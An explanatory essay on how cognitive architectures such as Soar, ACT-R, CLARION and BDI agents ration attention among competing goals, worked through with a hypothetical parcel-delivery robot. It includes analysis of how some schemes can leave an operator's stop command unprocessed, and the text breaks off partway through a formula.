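# How goals compete for attention and resources in cognitive architectures

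## Why must an agent with several goals ration its attention?

A cognitive architecture consists of the parts of an artificial agent that stay the same while its knowledge and goals change from task to task: its memory systems, its procedure for choosing what to do next, and its ways of learning. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) estimates that there are around three hundred such architectures and compares 84 of them. An architecture is only part of an agent. For example, Soar, one of the best-known architectures, has no perceptual system for physical sensors, but Rosie, an agent that runs on Soar, does.

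Symbolic architectures represent facts and goals as discrete symbols and manipulate them with explicit instructions, often production rules that pair a condition with an action: *if* the battery is below 20% and a charger is free, *then* create the goal of reaching that charger. Emergent architectures use networks of simple units, in which a goal may not correspond to any single item. Hybrid architectures combine the two, and according to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, most designs that appeared after 2000 are hybrids. Symbolic systems and many hybrids keep each goal as a separate record that people can read and the system can attach a number to.

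Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office building. Its designers give it 100 units of attention to divide among three goals: 60 for delivering parcels, 30 for keeping its battery charged, and 10 for obeying an operator's stop command. These are top-level goals, meaning they come from designers or users and are not derived by the robot. When the robot works out that it needs the lift to reach the fourth floor, it creates the subgoal "get to the lift". A subgoal is a goal the robot adopts because it believes achieving it will help with another goal.

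Architectures differ in the kind of number they attach to such items. Activation determines how easily the system can currently retrieve or use an item, so the door code that the robot used a minute ago has higher activation than last month's code. Priority affects how soon or how often the system processes an item, and priorities have no fixed total. Items exchange attention currency for processing, and the total amount of currency normally stays constant, as in the OpenCog project, so one item can gain currency only if others lose it. If the robot's numbers are priorities, the charging goal must rise from 30 to above 60 to overtake delivery, which it can do without changing any other priority. If they are currency, transferring 16 units from delivery to charging is enough, since this leaves charging with 46 and delivery with 44.

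(The literature is not consistent about these words. Helgason, Nivel and Thórisson (2012), in *On Attention Mechanisms for AGI Architectures*, use "activation" for the priority of a process and "salience" for the priority of a piece of data.)

The robot would need none of this if it could process everything at once. Helgason and colleagues observe that the real world supplies far more information than any agent can take in within the time it has, and they define attention as the management of that shortage. While the robot is comparing routes to the fourth floor, it can't use that time to estimate whether its battery will last.

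### Simon's serial processor

The classic account of how one processor can serve many goals, Simon's *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), is about people. It was a response to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained in 1963 that human activity serves many motives at once and that computer programs do not. Simon conceded that most programs of the day had a single top-level goal, but denied that doing one thing at a time limited them to one.

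Simon considered the human nervous system basically serial, in that its processes affect only a few items in memory within about a tenth of a second. His evidence was partly the narrow span of attention and partly an argument about coordination. He argued that if two components run in parallel and each depends on the other's results, each needs information about how recent those results are, so something must synchronize them, and the synchronizer is itself serial. The coordination argument also applies to machines with many processors. The delivery robot could plan trips to the charger and the fourth floor simultaneously, but it can't make both trips at once because it has only one set of wheels.

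A serial processor typically runs a hierarchy of routines. Simon's example is walking to the 1400 block, which calls "walk the length of a block" and "cross an intersection" in turn until the walker arrives. Everything the system does then serves the routine at the top, which makes it look single-minded. For any other goal to get a turn, routines have to end, and Simon listed four ways in which they can:

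- The routine achieves its aim.
- It gets close enough, which Simon called satisficing. A chess program might stop searching once it finds a move that wins at least a pawn.
- It runs out of its allotted time and takes the best option so far ("impatience").
- It has tried its set of methods and they have failed ("discouragement").

Goals can queue if their routines end, with each new goal waiting until the program for the earlier one has terminated. Simon required that the goals together need only a small fraction of the available time, on average, and that each goal arise long enough before it must be achieved. For the robot, the second condition means that if a delivery takes at most 12 minutes and the drive to the charger takes 5, the charging goal must join the queue with at least 17 minutes of charge left when one delivery is ahead of it, or 41 when three are. Where needs recur regularly,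 a fixed cycle with a slot for each goal can supplement or replace the queue.

Simon also pointed out that one activity can serve several goals, so the agent need not divide its time between them. A gentleman at dinner satisfies his hunger, wears his dinner jacket and eats food he obtained legally, and Simon saw no need to single out one of these criteria as "the goal". The robot also serves two goals at once if it picks a delivery route that passes a charger.

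Handling goals in a queue fails when something urgent can't wait its turn. Simon's remedy was an interrupt system that checks for urgent conditions almost continuously and can set the running program aside. For hunger and thirst, he proposed a drive that grows with the hours of deprivation and interrupts when it crosses a threshold. He identified this interrupt mechanism with emotion. The checking uses processing even when nothing urgent happens, and a stimulus that keeps interrupting can also disrupt the response to itself. Helgason and colleagues describe the same trade-off in machines. A system that concentrates too much on its current goals misses important events, but watching too much for events slows its tasks. They concluded that a system has to learn the right balance from experience because it depends on the surroundings.

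Simon argues in this paper, without running an experiment of his own, that queuing, stopping and interruption are *sufficient* for a serial processor to serve many needs. The argument seems right, especially since working programs already had rudimentary versions of these mechanisms. But he gives no rule for where to set the thresholds or how much thought each goal deserves.

### The ideal rule, and why nobody can follow it

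Decision theory can be used to decide how much thought a goal deserves. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) treated each step of a game program's search as a decision, like a move on the board. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), which dates from around 1990 although its online copy is dated 2013, describes the resulting procedure. The program repeatedly performs the computation with the highest expected benefit minus cost. When no computation's expected benefit exceeds its cost, the program makes the move that looks best.

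If $\mu_i$ is the agent's current estimate of the value of action $i$, the net value of a single computation $c$ is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i' \big] - \max_i \mu_i - \mathrm{cost}(c)$$

where $\mu_i'$ is the estimate after the computation. Suppose route A saves the robot 6 minutes for certain, while route B saves either 8 minutes or none, with equal chances. Without further thought the robot takes A. If it checks the map first, half the time it learns that B saves 8 and switches, and half the time it stays with A, for an average of 7. The check is worth one minute, so the robot should make it if it costs 12 seconds and skip it if it costs two minutes. A computation that could not change the robot's choice is worth nothing, however much it would reveal.

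One weakness of the formula is that it evaluates each computation as if it were the last. Suppose the map shows route B in two halves, and each half, independently, is equally likely to add 2 minutes to B's expected saving of 4 or subtract 2. One good result raises B to 6, which only ties with A, so a single check has no benefit and the robot stops thinking. But two good results, which occur a quarter of the time, raise B to 8. Checking the second half only when the first looks good saves an expected 30 seconds and takes an expected 18. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that whenever the one-step rule recommends more computation, the optimal policy also computes. So when the rule is wrong about when to stop, it stops too early.

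Even so, the shortcut can work well. Russell's program won six of eight games of Othello against a standard search six levels deep, and it examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games is a small sample, and Russell called the results preliminary, but luck is unlikely to explain a sixtyfold difference in positions examined.

An agent could drop the shortcut and compute the value of more thinking exactly. But reasoning about which reasoning to do, called metareasoning, uses the same processor and time as the reasoning it is meant to reduce. Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, considered a Mars rover that has to plan while a sandstorm approaches. In Lin's formal version of the problem, each state combines a situation in the world with a stage of the planner's own computation. Solving this larger problem is at most polynomially harder than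 solving the original one, but it is still harder, so the rover now has to decide how long to spend deciding how long to think, and the regress has no end. Setting up the larger problem may also require running the planner until it finishes, which leaves no thinking to save. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, concluded that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, because it reaches the same solution with more computation, while a modest amount can beat both.

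*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, shows that rationing computation among several goals can be hard even without uncertainty. In their example, a newspaper company has to plan delivery routes in three cities overnight and knows exactly how much each hour of computation on each city would save. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, the whole allocation changes, and it should spend all six on the third city to save 4. They proved that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. The difficulty comes from computations that yield nothing until some set-up work is complete. The problem becomes tractable when each extra hour yields less than the one before.

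Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed that designers look for the program that does best on a given machine in a given environment, rather than ask the agent to optimize each episode of thought. An attention budget fits this approach because it is a simple rule that replaces a calculation too demanding to run. Its quality depends on how well the designer chose the numbers, since nothing in the robot establishes that thinking about parcels is worth six times as much as thinking about the stop command.

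### Four design choices

Any such rule involves four separate decisions, and robots with the same goals and the same 60, 30 and 10 can behave very differently depending on how their designers make those decisions.

Which goals compete for attention depends partly on how the system stores them. With a goal stack, the system works on the newest subgoal first, and the goal beneath it waits. A robot that has stacked "get to the lift" on top of "deliver the parcel" will not weigh charging against either of them unless something interrupts it. A goal list keeps all the goals available for comparison and inspection.

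Ranking goals also requires deciding where their priorities come from and whether they change. In NARS, a reasoning system by Pei Wang, the developer sets priorities for the original goals, and the system assigns them to the goals it generates itself. Helgason and colleagues consider the developer's role a defect because it leaves part of the work of attention to someone outside the system, which limits its autonomy. An operator who wants some control over what the system attends to might well prefer this arrangement.

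A ranking still has to become processor time. Under winner-takes-all, the highest-ranked goal gets every cycle until the ranking changes. Under proportional sharing, each goal gets cycles in proportion to its units. With the robot's numbers held fixed, 100 cycles go as follows:

| Goal | Units | Winner-takes-all | Proportional sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliver parcels | 60 | 100 | 60 |
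| Keep the battery charged | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Obey the stop command | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The winner-takes-all robot keeps delivering as long as there are parcels, so in a busy building its battery runs out. It also never processes the stop command. Simon's growing drive would fix the first problem. As the charge falls, units of attention move from delivery to charging, and once charging has the most, the robot heads for the charger with its full attention. To fix the second problem, the stop goal would need a similar jump as soon as the operator presses the button.

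Proportional sharing gives all three goals some processor time, but the robot's response time depends on how the cycles are scheduled. Suppose each cycle lasts a tenth of a second. If the robot gives the stop goal every tenth cycle in a fixed rotation, it notices a command within a second. If it draws goals by lottery with the same odds, the average wait is one second, but about once in a hundred times the wait exceeds 4.4 seconds, by which time a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has travelled more than six metres. Shares of processor time also don't translate directly into shares of behaviour. The delivery goal may produce a plan to turn left while the charging goal produces a plan to turn right, and the robot needs another rule to decide which plan controls the wheels.

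The remaining decision is how subgoals get resources from their parent goal. Suppose the delivery goal creates three subgoals: find the lift, get the door code, and check the recipient's room. If the parent has to share its own 60 units with them, the stop goal keeps its 10 units in 100. If each subgoal instead receives a copy of the parent's 60, delivery and its subgoals hold 240 units out of 280, and the stop goal's share of the cycles falls from 10% to under 4%, even though it still has 10 units. If goals keep creating subgoals this way, the stop goal eventually starves: it stays on the list but gets too little processing to affect what the robot does.

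## How do Soar, ACT-R and CLARION hold goals and pick the one to work on?

The goal stack goes back to the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the late 1950s. GPS used means-ends analysis, in which it compared the current situation with its goal and looked for an action that would reduce the difference. If something blocked that action, GPS made clearing the obstacle a subgoal and set the original goal aside until it had achieved the subgoal.

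The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle psychologists often use to study this kind of reasoning, shows how the goals pile up. Disks of different sizes sit on three pegs, and the player moves one disk at a time without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Suppose disks 1 to 4, numbered from smallest to largest, are on peg A, and disk 4 has to get to peg C. Disk 3 must first move to B, which requires moving disk 2 to C, which in turn requires moving disk 1 to B. The solver *pushes* these four goals onto the stack in that order. Only the newest is possible, so the solver moves disk 1 and *pops* the finished goal, which removes it from the stack. "Disk 2 to C" is now on top and possible, so the solver moves disk 2 and pops that goal too. The next goal is "disk 3 to B", but disk 1 is in the way on B, so the solver pushes a new subgoal to move it.

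A stack suits the steps of a single plan, but not unrelated goals such as the parcel robot's deliveries and charging, because the order in which they arrive has little to do with how urgent they are. *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) argues that early researchers adopted the stack as a simplification. They were studying how people break a task into parts, so they assumed that a waiting goal would be available whenever the solver needed it.

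### Soar creates a subgoal when it gets stuck

Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, chooses between *operators* rather than goals. An operator can be a physical action, such as turning a wheel, or a mental step, such as retrieving a fact. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes the cycle that Soar repeats while the agent runs. Suppose the parcel robot runs on Soar and is at a junction, carrying a parcel for the fourth floor, with 25% of its battery left.

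1. **Input.** Soar copies the sensor readings into working memory.
2. **Elaboration.** Every rule that matches working memory fires, many of them in parallel. One rule infers from the reading of 25% that the battery is low. Others propose the operators "go to the lift" and "go to the charger". Others evaluate these proposals by creating *preferences*, which can rank one operator above another, mark one as the best or worst available, or reject it. The phase ends when no more rules fire.
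3. **Selection.** A fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects one operator.
4. **Application.** The rules for that operator carry it out, for instance by writing a motor command into working memory.
5. **Output.** Soar sends the command to the motors and starts again.

In this cycle, the charging goal competes with delivery only through the operators that rules propose to achieve it and the preferences that favour those operators. The goal has no number of its own. A rule such as "if the battery is low, prefer the charger to the lift" is enough to decide between the two. Programmers who want a 60–30–10 split have to write rules that produce it, although Soar also has numeric preferences, which estimate an operator's future reward and which it can adjust by reinforcement learning. A proposal lasts only as long as its conditions hold, so "go to the charger" disappears by itself once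 the battery is full.

The rules sometimes don't single out one operator. If they mark several as equally good, Soar picks one of those at random. Otherwise it reaches an *impasse* and creates a *substate*, a new workspace linked to the original state, and runs the same cycle there.

| Impasse | What has gone wrong | Goal of the substate | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State no-change | No rule proposes an operator | Find something to do | The lift is out of order and no rule covers this |
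| Operator tie or conflict | The preferences don't single out one operator | Work out which operator is best | The robot has no rule for choosing between lift and charger |
| Operator no-change | Soar has selected an operator but can't complete it at once | Carry out the operator | "Go to the lift" requires a route |

(An operator no-change can also mean only that an action takes time. If the robot has called the lift and the lift is on its way, the robot should just wait.)

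To break the tie, the robot might simulate both options in the substate. It finds that delivering first would leave 8% of the battery, while charging first would delay the parcel by twenty minutes, so it creates a preference in the original state for the lift. Once this preference breaks the tie, Soar automatically deletes the substate and the simulation in it.

This gives "subgoal" an unusual meaning. According to Soar's current manual, the goal in a substate is to resolve the impasse. In a tie, the robot's subgoal is therefore about its own decision rather than about lifts. The subgoal in an operator no-change is closer to the ordinary meaning. Soar's tutorial describes it as applying the selected operator, which for the robot means getting to the lift. In both cases, the architecture creates the subgoal because it lacks the knowledge to continue, and removes it when the impasse is resolved.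 Programmers can separately store long-lived goals in working memory as ordinary data.

An impasse can occur inside a substate, so substates stack up like the goals in GPS. But goals lower in the stack can still affect behaviour, because Soar keeps the original state in working memory and its rules continue to fire there. Suppose the battery drops to 5% while the robot is planning its route to the lift, and a rule responds by rejecting "go to the lift". Soar then drops the operator, along with the substate that was planning the route. The designer has to write that rule, but doesn't need a separate interrupt system of the kind Simon proposed.

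Soar also learns from each impasse through a process called chunking. It traces which rules and retrieved facts led to the result and combines them into a new rule. The next time the same conditions hold, the new rule produces the preference immediately and no impasse occurs. Laird notes in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) that Soar has to learn such a rule only once. Chunking makes the robot faster but its decisions harder to follow. The first time, a log of its substates shows it weighing the battery against the parcel, but the next time the log shows only that it went to the lift. Finding out why then requires reading the conditions of the new rule.

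Even the top-level goal may be missing from working memory. The manual's standard example is a program that stacks three blocks into a tower, with A on B and B on C. The program never stores a description of that tower as a goal. Instead, one of its rules recognises the finished tower and halts Soar. The manual recommends explicit goals for many purposes but says that some goals are hard to represent explicitly. Soar prescribes no format for them, so an agent has a readable goal list only if its programmer wrote one.

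### ACT-R spreads a fixed supply of activation

John Anderson and colleagues designed ACT-R mainly to model human thinking. It has much less working memory than Soar, with a fixed set of *buffers* that each hold one *chunk*, a small record with labelled slots. The robot's goal buffer might contain a chunk with the slots "task: deliver", "item: parcel 17" and "destination: fourth floor". Production rules usually include a condition on the goal buffer, so a rule about charging can't fire while the buffer contains a delivery goal. When several rules match, ACT-R fires one, and the choice depends on each rule's learned *utility*, which reflects past rewards.

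When a rule puts a new goal into the buffer, the new goal replaces the old one. The old chunk isn't lost, because ACT-R saves the contents of a cleared buffer to long-term memory, but the agent has to retrieve it before it can work on it again. Whether it succeeds depends on the chunk's activation. Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (2004), use the equation

$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}$$

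Here $B_i$ is the base-level activation of chunk $i$, which is higher for chunks that the agent has used often or recently. The sum adds the effect of context. Each item $j$ in the current goal is a source of activation with weight $W_j$, and $S_{ji}$ is the strength of the association between that item and the chunk. The items share a fixed total weight equally. This total is normally 1, so each of $n$ items has a weight of $1/n$.

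Suppose the robot needs the door code for the fourth floor, and its goal contains two items, "parcel 17" and "fourth floor". Only "fourth floor" is associated with the code, with a strength of 1.5. Each item has a weight of 0.5, so the context adds 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 to the code's activation. If the goal also contains the recipient's name and a deadline, each of the four items has a weight of 0.25, and the context adds only 0.375. Retrieval time in ACT-R is proportional to $e^{-A}$, where $A$ is activation, so retrieving the code now takes about 45% longer. Retrieval may also fail, because ACT-R can't retrieve chunks whose activation is below a threshold. If the code's base level is 0 and the threshold is 0.5, the robot can retrieve the code with two items in its goal but not with four, ignoring the random noise that ACT-R adds to activation.

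The extra items lower the door code's activation here because they are irrelevant to it. If all four had an association of 1.5 with the code, the context would add the full 1.5. Although the source weights have a fixed total, activation does not, so frequent use can make the door code more active without making any other chunk less active.

In the current version of ACT-R, activation can spread from the contents of buffers in general, not only from the goal, according to Laird's comparison, which uses the 2020 ACT-R manual. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, a July 2026 review, describes the rest of the design much as Anderson and colleagues did: rules compete when they match the buffers, and activation determines how readily the agent can retrieve everything else.

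Laird also points out that neither architecture lets the agent read or directly change its own activation values. He calls this a "wall" between an agent's data and the numbers about that data. The robot can't decide to make the stop command more active, but it can raise the command's activation indirectly by rehearsing it. Programmers can still inspect the values. Soar also stores activation values, but it uses them mostly to guide retrieval from long-term memory and doesn't use them to choose an operator.

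### Do people keep a perfect goal stack?

ACT-R used to have a goal stack too. In the 1998 version, a rule could push a goal and pop it later, and retrieval was instant and free of errors. Since ACT-R is a theory of the human mind, this implies that people retrieve goals the same way, which the Tower of Hanoi can test. In the four-disk problem, the solver has to set aside the goal "disk 3 to B" for five to ten seconds while thinking about other disks.

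Anderson and Scott Douglass (2001) found evidence against the stack when they analysed how long people took over each move in 15-move problems. Forming, storing and retrieving goals all affected these times, retrieval most of all, and the goals faded much as other memories do. Their model therefore stored goals as ordinary chunks in long-term memory, but it kept one feature of the stack, a pointer from each subgoal to its parent. Altmann and Trafton observe that, because of the pointer, the model can fail to retrieve a goal but never retrieves the wrong one.

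Altmann and Trafton removed the pointers as well. In their model, whichever goal is most active directs behaviour, and a goal's activation is

$$m = \ln\frac{n}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the system has retrieved the goal and $T$ is the goal's age, here in seconds. A retrieval takes about a tenth of a second, so the system can strengthen a new goal by retrieving it many times in a row.

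Suppose the parcel robot stored its goals like this and spent 1.5 seconds strengthening "deliver the parcel", bringing that goal to an activation of 2.5. After five seconds of other work, the activation has fallen to 1.8, and a visitor rings the bell. If the robot spends only half a second strengthening "let the visitor in", the new goal reaches 2.0 and the robot switches to it. But the new goal fades faster than the older one, and about 0.3 seconds later the robot goes back to its delivery, leaving the visitor outside. If the robot spends 1.5 seconds on the visitor goal, that goal stays ahead, which becomes a problem once the visitor is inside. Altmann and Trafton conclude that a system has to strengthen each goal enough to use it now, but not so much that it interferes later.

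To return to an older goal, the system needs a cue that it attends to both when it sets the goal aside and when it tries to retrieve it. In the Tower of Hanoi, the disks can serve as cues. For the robot, the cue might be the sight of the parcel. Five seconds after the bell, the visitor goal has an activation of 1.9 and the delivery goal 1.5. If the parcel has an association of 1.5 with the delivery goal and shares the source activation with one other item, it adds 0.75, and the robot resumes its delivery. If the parcel shares the source activation with three other items, it adds only 0.375. This raises the delivery goal to 1.86, just below the visitor goal, so the robot stays at the door.

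Altmann and Trafton tested the model on data that Anderson and two colleagues published in 1993. The participants had learned to solve the puzzle by setting goals from the largest disk to the smallest. In four-disk problems, they took 9.7 seconds on the first move, 6.6 on the ninth and 5.4 on the thirteenth, and between 2 and about 3 seconds on each of the others. In the model, the slow moves are the points where the solver plans a new sequence of goals and spends one or two seconds strengthening each goal. The sequences get shorter because the largest disks are already in place. The model accounted for 99% of the variance in the times for four-disk problems and 95% for five-disk problems. When Altmann and Trafton disabled its retrieval of goals, the figure for five-disk problems fell to 52%.

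These fits show that people remember goals between moves, but aren't evidence against a stack, because a stack-based model fitted the times equally well. Errors are better evidence, because a solver with a perfect stack always takes the minimum number of moves (15 for the four-disk problems and 31 for the five-disk ones).

| Problem | Stack model | Altmann and Trafton's model | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
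| Four disks | 15 | 17.7 | 19.2 |
| Five disks | 31 | 50.6 | 53.5 |

Altmann and Trafton had fixed all of the model's settings when they fitted it to the times, so these are real predictions. They emphasise that both are within 10% of the observed numbers, which is a little generous, since any solver has to make most of the moves. The model predicted 2.7 unnecessary moves on the smaller problem, where people made 4.2, and 19.6 on the larger one, where people made 22.5. It underestimated human error by more than a third on the smaller problem, but it did much better than a model that predicts no errors.

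Interruptions also slow people down in ways that a perfect stack can't explain. *Interrupting Problem Solving* reports two experiments in which people had to leave a problem for a brief, unrelated activity. They needed extra time to resume their goals, especially when the activity was demanding or came early in the problem. *Interruption of the tower of London task* used a similar puzzle and found that the delay grew with the length and complexity of the interruption. If goals fade over time, that would explain the effect of length. The effect of complexity suggests that the content of the interruption also interferes, perhaps because a complex activity creates more goals.

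Some evidence also conflicts with the activation model. Ulrich Mayr and Steven Keele (2000) found that people are reluctant to return to a task they have just left, but under the model a recent goal should be the easiest to resume. Altmann and Trafton acknowledge the conflict and reply that the stack doesn't explain the finding either.

A computer can store a perfect stack, so human forgetfulness is no reason for an engineer to avoid one. A finding by Kurt VanLehn and colleagues (1989), which Altmann and Trafton also cite, is more relevant to machines. When a task doesn't require people to finish the newest goal first, they take up their goals in highly idiosyncratic orders. The robot's deliveries and charging don't require that order either, but a stack imposes it. However, a stack lets an observer see what the agent will do next by looking at the top item. If goals compete through noisy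 activation, the observer can calculate only how likely each one is to win.

### Several goals at once

A person can drive and hold a conversation at the same time, which is hard to model with one goal in one buffer. In *Threaded Cognition* (2008), Salvucci and Taatgen extended ACT-R so that its goal buffer can hold several goals. A *thread* is all the processing done for one goal. They compare the mind to a cook with several orders. The fish can bake while the pasta boils, but two dishes have to take turns if they need the oven at different temperatures or need the cook at the same moment.

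The cook corresponds to the part of ACT-R that fires rules, one at a time, at 50 milliseconds each. Vision, hearing, memory and the hands correspond to the oven and the stove. They can all work at the same time, but each handles only one request at a time. No scheduler assigns these resources. Instead, every thread follows the same three principles:

- It is greedy, in that it requests a resource as soon as it needs one.
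- It is polite, in that it releases the resource as soon as it has finished with it.
- When several threads are ready to fire a rule, the one that has waited longest since its last rule goes first.

In one example, a person presses a key in response to a pattern on a screen and says "one" in response to a low tone. One rule takes the first 50 milliseconds to start processing the pattern visually, and another takes the next 50 to start processing the tone. The rule for the key press fires at 135 milliseconds and the rule for the spoken word at 220. Neither task delays the other, because the rules never need to fire at the same moment. If the tone also calls for a key press, the second press has to wait until the hand has finished the first.

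Salvucci and Taatgen argue that people can't depend on learning a separate scheduler for each combination of tasks, because someone who has often washed dishes and often done mental arithmetic, but never both together, can combine them at the first attempt. A general-purpose scheduler would avoid this objection. David Kieras and colleagues (2000) built two for a rival architecture, EPIC, but neither matched human performance on a task that combined tracking a target with making choices, so they returned to a scheduler written for that task. A good general scheduler may still be possible, and Salvucci and Taatgen themselves allow extra supervisory threads for more complicated planning, though they think people usually manage without them.

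For the parcel robot, the rule about waiting threads prevents delivery from shutting out the stop command. If the operator presses the stop button while the delivery thread is constantly firing rules, the stop thread goes next because it hasn't fired a rule for a long time. It waits only for the current rule to end, which takes at most 50 milliseconds. The units of 60, 30 and 10 don't affect this. But threads can't take a resource away from each other. If the delivery thread has just told the wheels to drive forward five metres at 1.5 metres per second, the stop request has to wait more than three seconds for the wheels to finish. The designer can solve this by giving the wheels only very short commands. A thread can also block others by requesting a result and never collecting it, although Salvucci and Taatgen doubt that agents would learn to do so.

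In 3CAPS, an architecture by Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter, many rules can fire at once, and they work by passing activation from one item to another. The system needs activation both to keep items in memory and to process them, and the total is capped. When the demands exceed the cap, 3CAPS scales them all back by the same proportion. Suppose the cap is 100 units and the robot uses 60 for delivery, 30 for charging and 10 for the stop command. It then begins comparing routes, which needs another 40. Total demand is now 140, so 3CAPS cuts each amount to five sevenths. Delivery gets 43 units, charging 21, the route comparison 29 and the stop command 7. If an item needs at least 8 units to trigger any rules, the robot no longer responds to the stop command, even though the command's importance hasn't changed. The route comparison also slows down, because its items receive less activation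 at a time.

The later version, 4CAPS, has several processing centres that correspond roughly to regions of the brain, each with its own cap on activation. A route comparison that needs a lot of activation takes it from the stop command only if both depend on the same centre, or if an overloaded centre passes work to another.

Salvucci and Taatgen prefer serving one request at a time to sharing a capacity because the resulting theory is easier to refute. Their model is the special case of a capacity model in which every process needs the whole capacity. Modellers who use a shared capacity also have to choose its limit and how much of it each process needs, which gives them more freedom to fit any data. This is a good reason for psychologists to start with the stricter theory, but it matters little to engineers, who can choose whichever system behaves better.

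### CLARION puts drives behind the goals

In Soar and ACT-R, top-level goals come from the programmer or from instructions, but Ron Sun's architecture CLARION models where an agent's goals come from. *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, by Wilson, Helie and Sun, distinguishes *drives* from goals. Drives are implicit needs, some physical, such as hunger and thirst, and others social, such as the desire for recognition. Goals are explicit and specific. Many drives are active at the same time, but the agent pursues only one goal at a time.

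The strength of a drive depends on a deficit (how hungry the agent is) and a stimulus (whether there is food nearby). Two of Wilson and colleagues' examples are

$$ds_{\text{food}} = 0.95 \times \max(0.30 \times \text{deficit},\ \text{stimulus} \times \text{deficit})$$

$$ds_{\text{recognition}} = 0.40 \times \text{deficit} \times \text{stimulus} + 0.10$$

We can adapt these to the parcel robot by treating a low battery as hunger and undelivered parcels as a lack of recognition. If the battery deficit is 0.4 and the charger is in full view (a stimulus of 1), the battery drive is 0.38. If the delivery deficit is 0.5 and its stimulus is 1, the delivery drive is 0.30.

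CLARION has two ways to turn drives into a goal. Under winner-take-all, the strongest drive wins and the agent adopts whichever goal serves it best, so the robot heads for the charger. Under the balance of interests, which Wilson and colleagues prefer, every drive votes for several goals. The score of a goal $g$ is

$$\mathrm{Act}_g = \sum_d \mathrm{Relevance}_{d,g} \times ds_d$$

where the relevance measures how well the goal has satisfied that drive in the past. Suppose one of the parcels is for a room next to the charger.

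| Possible goal | Relevance to battery | Relevance to deliveries | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the charger | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Deliver to the fourth floor | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Deliver to the room next to the charger | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

The vote picks a compromise that winner-take-all selection misses. CLARION also gives the current goal a bonus, so that small changes in the drives don't make the agent switch back and forth between goals.

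Sun's group describes CLARION's goal structure as either a list or a stack. Wilson and colleagues call the list realistic and the stack too idealised, because a stack loses much of the subtlety with which people coordinate their goals, but *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*, a 2012 tutorial by Wilson, Sun and Lynch, includes both. The order of goals in the list doesn't matter. Each goal has an activation that rises whenever the system sets the goal and then decays, and the system chooses among goals at random, with more active goals more likely to be chosen. If activation decays with the square root of time, a goal set one second ago might have an activation of 1 and a goal set four seconds ago 0.5. At a "temperature" (the degree of randomness) of 0.25, the system chooses the newer goal 88% of the time. The list therefore behaves much like a stack, but it also lets the agent alternate between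 two goals, which a stack doesn't allow.

Factors other than drives can also change a goal in CLARION. In one simulation, the agent began with the goal of ordinary reasoning about a question. When the agent had a lot of knowledge about the topic but couldn't reach the conclusion, CLARION switched the goal to reasoning from the agent's lack of knowledge. Wilson and colleagues compare this to a person who concludes that Henry Kissinger can't be six foot six because they would have heard if he were.

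The drives that produce an explicit goal are harder to read than the goal itself. Wilson and colleagues describe the process that generates drives as not readily accessible to the agent, and neural networks do most of the goal setting. In the formulas above, if the charger is out of sight, its stimulus is 0 and the battery drive is 0.95 × 0.30 × deficit, which is only 0.285 when the battery is completely empty. The delivery drive is still 0.30, so unless another goal outscores both, the robot carries on towards the fourth floor until it stops moving. Throughout, its goal structure contains the goal "deliver to the fourth floor" but doesn't show that charging could not have won while the charger was out of sight.

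## When does a planning agent adopt, suspend or drop a goal?

In Soar, a subgoal ends when the impasse behind it ends, whereas a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent keeps a goal until it has a reason to drop it. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who wrote about people in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Engineers took it up in the late 1980s, and developers have since used BDI agents in air traffic control, manufacturing and electronic auctions (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2013, *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents*).

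The parcel robot's *beliefs* are whatever it takes to be true, such as that room 412 is on the fourth floor, and they may be wrong. Its *desires* are the states it would like to bring about, and these can conflict. For example, it may have requests to deliver two parcels by noon but time for only one. Its *intentions* are the desires it has committed to, together with its plans for achieving them. Intentions have to be consistent with each other, so the robot can intend only one of the two deliveries.

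Bratman argued that intending to do something affects an agent's reasoning in ways that merely wanting to do it doesn't. Once the robot intends to take parcel 17 to the fourth floor, it has to work out how to get there. It also stops considering options that would prevent the delivery, such as accepting a job in the basement at the same time. And it doesn't weigh the delivery against everything else again at each corner. Commitment therefore spares the robot much of the work of deciding what to think about, which Russell and others found took so much computation.

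Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who turned Bratman's account into a formal logic in 1991, distinguished agents by what makes them give up an intention. A blindly committed delivery robot gives up only when it believes it has delivered the parcel, so it keeps looking for a recipient who has left the company. A single-minded robot also gives up when it believes delivery is impossible. An open-minded robot also gives up when it no longer has the goal, such as when the sender cancels the request.

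In *BDI Agents: From Theory to Practice* (1995), they describe the loop that the agent's interpreter runs:

1. It reads the queue of new events and lists plans that could respond to them. If a request for parcel 17 has arrived, the options might be to use the lift or the ramp.
2. It deliberates, which means choosing some of these options.
3. It adds the chosen plans to its intentions.
4. It carries out a step of an intention, such as calling the lift.
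5. It collects any events that have occurred in the meantime.
6. It drops intentions that have succeeded or become impossible.

Goals compete mainly in the second step, and the loop doesn't specify how the agent should choose.

### The life of a goal

Harland and colleagues worked out what an agent may do with a goal between adopting it and dropping it. They write a goal to achieve something as

$$\text{achieve}(\kappa, S, F)$$

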